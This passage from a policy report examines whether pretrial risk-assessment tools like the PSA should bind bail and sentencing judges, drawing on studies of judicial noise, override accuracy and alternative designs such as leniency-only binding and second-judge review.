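Researchers could measure the effect of tenure directly in New Jersey, where judges use the PSA. Judges there first serve for seven years and, if the governor and state senate reappoint them, can then stay until they are 70. Researchers could compare how often the same judge overrides the PSA in the year before reappointment and the year after. If judges follow the PSA partly to protect their jobs, they should override it more often once their jobs are safe. They would also have another year of experience by then, so researchers would need to compare them with colleagues who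 were not up for reappointment at the time.

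## Whether a tool should ever bind a judge

State legislatures could probably make a risk score binding on their own judges, but they have rarely tried. Garrett and Monahan (2020) noted in *Judging Risk* that states have made these tools advisory rather than presumptive or mandatory. Christopher Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, argues that this wastes much of their value. Under Slobogin's proposal, a court could normally jail someone before trial only if a well-validated tool rated that person high risk. A judge could depart from the result only on extremely persuasive evidence, such as a threat to kill a spouse. In this report's terms, the tool would be presumptive but nearly binding.

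Supporters of binding tools argue that courts should treat similar people alike but don't, because judges disagree with one another. They add that a tool gives the same answer for the same record and predicts missed hearings and new arrests at least as well as judges do. Letting judges override it whenever they like would therefore bring back the variation and mistakes that the tool could have removed.

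### How much judges vary

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the point about variation in their book *Noise*. In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein defines noise as unwanted variability in judgement and compares it to a lottery in which the result depends on which judge a person gets. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (Kahneman, 2021) cites a sentencing experiment in which the average sentence was seven years and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years.

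Evidence from real bail hearings supports this. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In the more serious misdemeanour cases, these magistrates chose between release on a personal bond and a secured bond, which requires money. For each of 21 magistrates, the researchers looked for a short decision tree that would reproduce the magistrate's decisions. Such a tree uses up to five yes-or-no questions in a row, about things like age, pending cases and earlier warrants.

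For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of decisions. That overstates the fit, because the researchers had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good simple tree could explain. If the trees fail on all of those, an 85% match falls to about 70% of all cases (0.82 × 0.85). Even so, most of these magistrates seem to have followed something like a formula most of the time.

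The magistrates followed different formulas. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, close to a coin toss. Judging by models of their decisions, two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

These results weaken the worry that a binding tool would replace careful individual judgement with a crude rule, since many defendants in Houston already get a crude rule and can't find out which one. But the researchers had no data on who later missed court, so they could not say whose rule was best, and they do not argue for replacing judges. A single rule would be more consistent even if it were a bad one, so the case for binding judges also needs evidence about how well the tool predicts.

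### What would jailed defendants have done?

The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases, using information that judges had at the hearing, and simulated what would have happened if the model had made the decisions. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The simulation did, however, show reductions in every category, including violence.

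Researchers running any such simulation see outcomes only for people whom judges released. If a judge jailed somebody whom the model would have released, nobody knows whether that person would have come to court. Researchers can't assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something worrying that the record leaves out.

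Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the fact that New York's judges differ in leniency and get their cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can use the model to choose ten of them to jail, count the missed hearings among the other 80, and compare that total with the strict judge's, without guessing how any jailed person would have behaved.

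This works only for making a lenient judge stricter. The headline figures also depend on releasing some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For these people, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have seen, and still found large gains.

In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein reports that judges in the study released 48.5% of the people whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and that 56.3% of those released missed court. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people accused of minor offenses and too harsh on low-risk people accused of serious ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. It probably did better because it applied their general approach without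 their inconsistency.

### Mistakes or different priorities

A judge may knowingly release a risky defendant out of concern for the defendant's small children, so a risky release doesn't necessarily mean the judge misjudged the risk. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a place where the law restricts what bail judges may consider, but judges might not follow the law strictly.

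Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that assumes less about what judges want. Roughly, it checks whether any consistent set of priorities could explain a judge's pattern of releases, given the information available. A strict judge can pass, but a judge fails by repeatedly releasing people from a riskier group while jailing people from a safer one when nothing else justifies the difference. In the New York data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't show that the other 80% predict well.

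Rambachan also compared ways of using an algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, letting an algorithm decide only the cases where judges make systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Letting it decide every case gave better or worse results depending on how one weighs missed hearings against time in jail. These findings support binding judges in some cases, but not in all.

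These results do not automatically apply to the tools that courts use. The New York model was complex and built for research, whereas the PSA adds up a few points. In Dane County, following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more mistakes and more needless cash bail than the commissioners' unaided decisions. Slobogin would bind judges only to a tool that researchers had trained on local data, rechecked regularly and found good at separating risky people from safe ones. In Multnomah County, the PSA had an AUC of 0.587 for missed hearings among people facing felony charges, which would hardly meet that standard.

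### Which judges override well

Judges who can override a tool do so. American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median judge in Kentucky rejected the state's default of release without money bail for about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk defendants. In Virginia, following the tool's advice would have raised the diversion rate by up to a quarter, but the rate fell from 34% to 33%.

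Slobogin also cites Kentucky, suggesting that releases there rose at first without an apparent increase in crime. Stevenson's findings fit this argument less well, since missed hearings and new arrests did rise. Researchers have to compare the judges' results with the tool's to know whether overrides waste its benefits.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm at the same release rate, so that strictness does not count as error. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them fail, meaning they miss court or commit a new offence. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have failed, the judge's overrides raised the failure rate by 2.5 percentage points.

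The actual average was 2.4 points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, but they were only about six of the 62 judges in the study.

The judges who were good at overriding the algorithm resembled their colleagues in politics and experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seemed to make better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also jailed more low-risk people just after handling a case in which another defendant was accused of committing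 a serious violent crime while on release.

These findings support limits on overrides for most bail judges, at least where the law requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also show that a completely binding tool would lose the benefit of the best judges' overrides. A court could try to let only those judges override, but it would need a great many cases to identify them, and defendants might reasonably object that their judge had less power than another in the same court.

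### Facts the tool cannot see

The most obvious reason to keep a tool advisory is that the record omits relevant facts. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the Harris County decisions that no simple decision tree could explain. In every case, the explanation was an error in the data, a charge or event outside the county, or a detail missing from the database. Two defendants, for example, faced the same class of family-assault charge, so a tool that used only the charge would have treated them alike. The magistrate refused one of them a personal bond because the violence in that case was much worse.

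Defenders of binding tools can answer that most judges use extra facts badly. Sunstein describes research by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that a defendant's mugshot helps predict the judge's decision and that judges are more likely to release people who look well groomed. Slobogin adds that a story about a deprived background may lead one judge to be lenient and another to see the defendant as dangerous.

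This is a good answer for impressions and life stories, but not for plain errors. A sensible binding rule would let the judge freely correct the tool's inputs and restrict only what the judge does with the result. If the judge in Reed's case could accept the hospital's letter and remove the missed hearing, Reed's scores would fall from 5 to 4 and the recommendation would change without an override.

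### Punishment is not a prediction

At sentencing, judges also have to decide what a person deserves. Kate Stith, a law professor, and José Cabranes, a federal judge, objected that "no mechanical solution can satisfy the demands of justice" (quoted in SuperSummary's guide to *Noise*). Virginia's judges acted on a similar view when they were lenient to young people with high risk scores.

For bail, Slobogin replies that the US Supreme Court treats detention before trial as regulation rather than punishment, so it doesn't depend on blame. For sentencing, Slobogin (2021) proposes that the law set a range according to what the offender deserves, and that an expert parole board use risk assessments to decide how long to hold the person within that range. The range might be two to four years for a 19-year-old robber and three to six for a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. A high risk score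 could keep the 19-year-old in prison for four years but no longer.

This is probably the best way to give prediction a large role without letting it decide everything, but someone still has to set the range. If judges set it case by case, much of the noise returns. If a sentencing grid sets it, people will disagree about whether the grid's ranges match what robbers deserve. No later outcome can prove either side right, so the evidence from bail courts gives little support to a binding tool for this part of a sentence.

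### One mistake in every case

A tool removes noise, but it repeats its own errors. Statisticians often measure inaccuracy by the average squared error, which splits into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that 60 months is the right sentence for a certain robbery. Judges average 60 months, with a standard deviation of 12, so their score is 0² + 12² = 144. A binding tool that always gives 68 months scores 8² + 0² = 64. By this measure the tool is far better, yet every robber serves eight months too long, whereas the judges' sentences were right on average. (That average is no comfort to the robber who got 80.)

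The best reply is that a uniform error is easier to fix. Once somebody discovers the extra eight months, correcting the table removes them for everyone, while no single change would make a hundred judges agree.

For bail, though, a binding tool can hide its own mistakes. If everyone with a score of 6 must be jailed, the court can't learn which of them would have come back for their hearings, so it can't tell whether the tool was wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues could test their algorithms only because judges differed in whom they released. To keep testing the tool, a court that bound its judges completely would have to make planned exceptions, for example by releasing a small random share of the people the tool would detain.

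### A judge who can answer for the decision

A person facing jail may also want someone who can listen to an objection and has to answer it. Slobogin replies that bail judges hardly ever explain themselves, whereas anyone can read the PSA's factors and challenge a wrong entry, and that the legislature would be answerable for the rule. That is a fair description of many bail courts, but a defendant who accepts every entry and argues that the rule doesn't fit the case still needs someone with the power to depart from it. Manchanda and colleagues call this recourse, and give it as a reason why courts will always need people.

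Public opinion is a poor guide to whether that need has been met. Simmons asked in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System* whether people would accept predictive algorithms as legitimate, and their acceptance now looks rather easy to get. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, even minimal human review made an algorithm's decisions seem about as fair as a judge's. Review closed the gap in perceived fairness fully among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

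Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A court could make a tool binding in practice and avoid controversy by keeping a judge to sign the results. Most people might accept this arrangement, but their approval would not show that the judge had read the results before signing.

### Designs between advice and command

Courts can choose an option between purely advisory and fully binding. Bowman (2012) told the U.S. Sentencing Commission that many kinds of guidelines could satisfy the Constitution while constraining judges more than the advisory system does, some slightly and others a great deal. Three such designs suit risk scores.

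| Design | If the tool recommends release | If the tool recommends detention |
|---|---|---|
| Binding only towards leniency | The judge must release | The judge decides |
| Binding unless a second judge agrees | Detention takes two judges | Release takes two judges |
| Presumptive, with published override rates | Detention needs an accepted reason | Release needs an accepted reason |

A tool that binds judges only when it recommends leniency protects people from strict judges without forcing anyone into jail. Albright found that even advisory recommendations of leniency raised the share of lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges expected less blame. A binding recommendation would shift all the blame to the legislature.

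The effect of a binding rule would depend on how harsh the judges were. In Dane County, commissioners who saw a lenient recommendation required cash bail in only 11% of cases, so the rule would change little there. It could change much more in a court like San Francisco's, for which Slobogin cites early figures on 2,298 arrestees.

| Share detained or recommended for detention | White | Black | Hispanic |
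|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 24% | 17% | 9% |
| Probation department | 39% | 43% | 27% |
| Judges | 58% | 65% | 52% |

Under a leniency-only rule, judges could have detained at most the share in the first row. The figures do not adjust for the seriousness of the charges, so judges may have had good reasons for some of the extra detentions. The rule would also need exceptions, because a murder suspect with no record gets the lowest PSA scores.

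Slobogin's own standard suggests that the asymmetry is right. He argues that detention should require a level of risk similar to probable cause, the standard for arrest, which judges in one survey equated with about 45% certainty. Yet a New Mexico study in his footnotes found that even if only people with the highest score, 6, were detained, detention would be a mistake for 71% of them. If that figure is right, even the highest score does not justify a presumption of detention for dangerousness, though a low score can still justify release.

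Requiring a second judge for an override could improve accuracy. Take the earlier example, in which the tool is right 70% of the time and each judge 65%, and suppose that all their errors are independent. If the first judge disagrees with the tool and the second judge decides between them, the result is a majority vote of three:

(0.7 × 0.65²) + (0.3 × 0.65²) + (0.7 × 2 × 0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 74%

That is more accurate than either the tool or a judge acting alone. But the second judge would have to review 44 of every 100 cases and form a view independently of the first. If judges simply approve each other's overrides, accuracy falls back to 65%. If the second judge were as unpredictable as Harris County's magistrates, whether an override succeeded would depend on who was on duty.

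Publishing override rates is the easiest of the three designs to carry out and probably the weakest. Angelova and colleagues found that skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so the rate doesn't distinguish between them. Public pressure can also push judges in one direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges in competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual behavior. A judge with a lifetime appointment would feel less of this pressure, but would also have less reason to care about the published rate.

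It would be more useful to publish how many people each judge released, how many of them missed court or committed new offences, and how many would have done so if the judge had released the same number of people, chosen by the tool's scores. A judge who often overrides the tool and does well by that measure should keep overriding it. The comparison needs hundreds of cases for each judge, so a small courthouse might have to wait years for a figure worth publishing.
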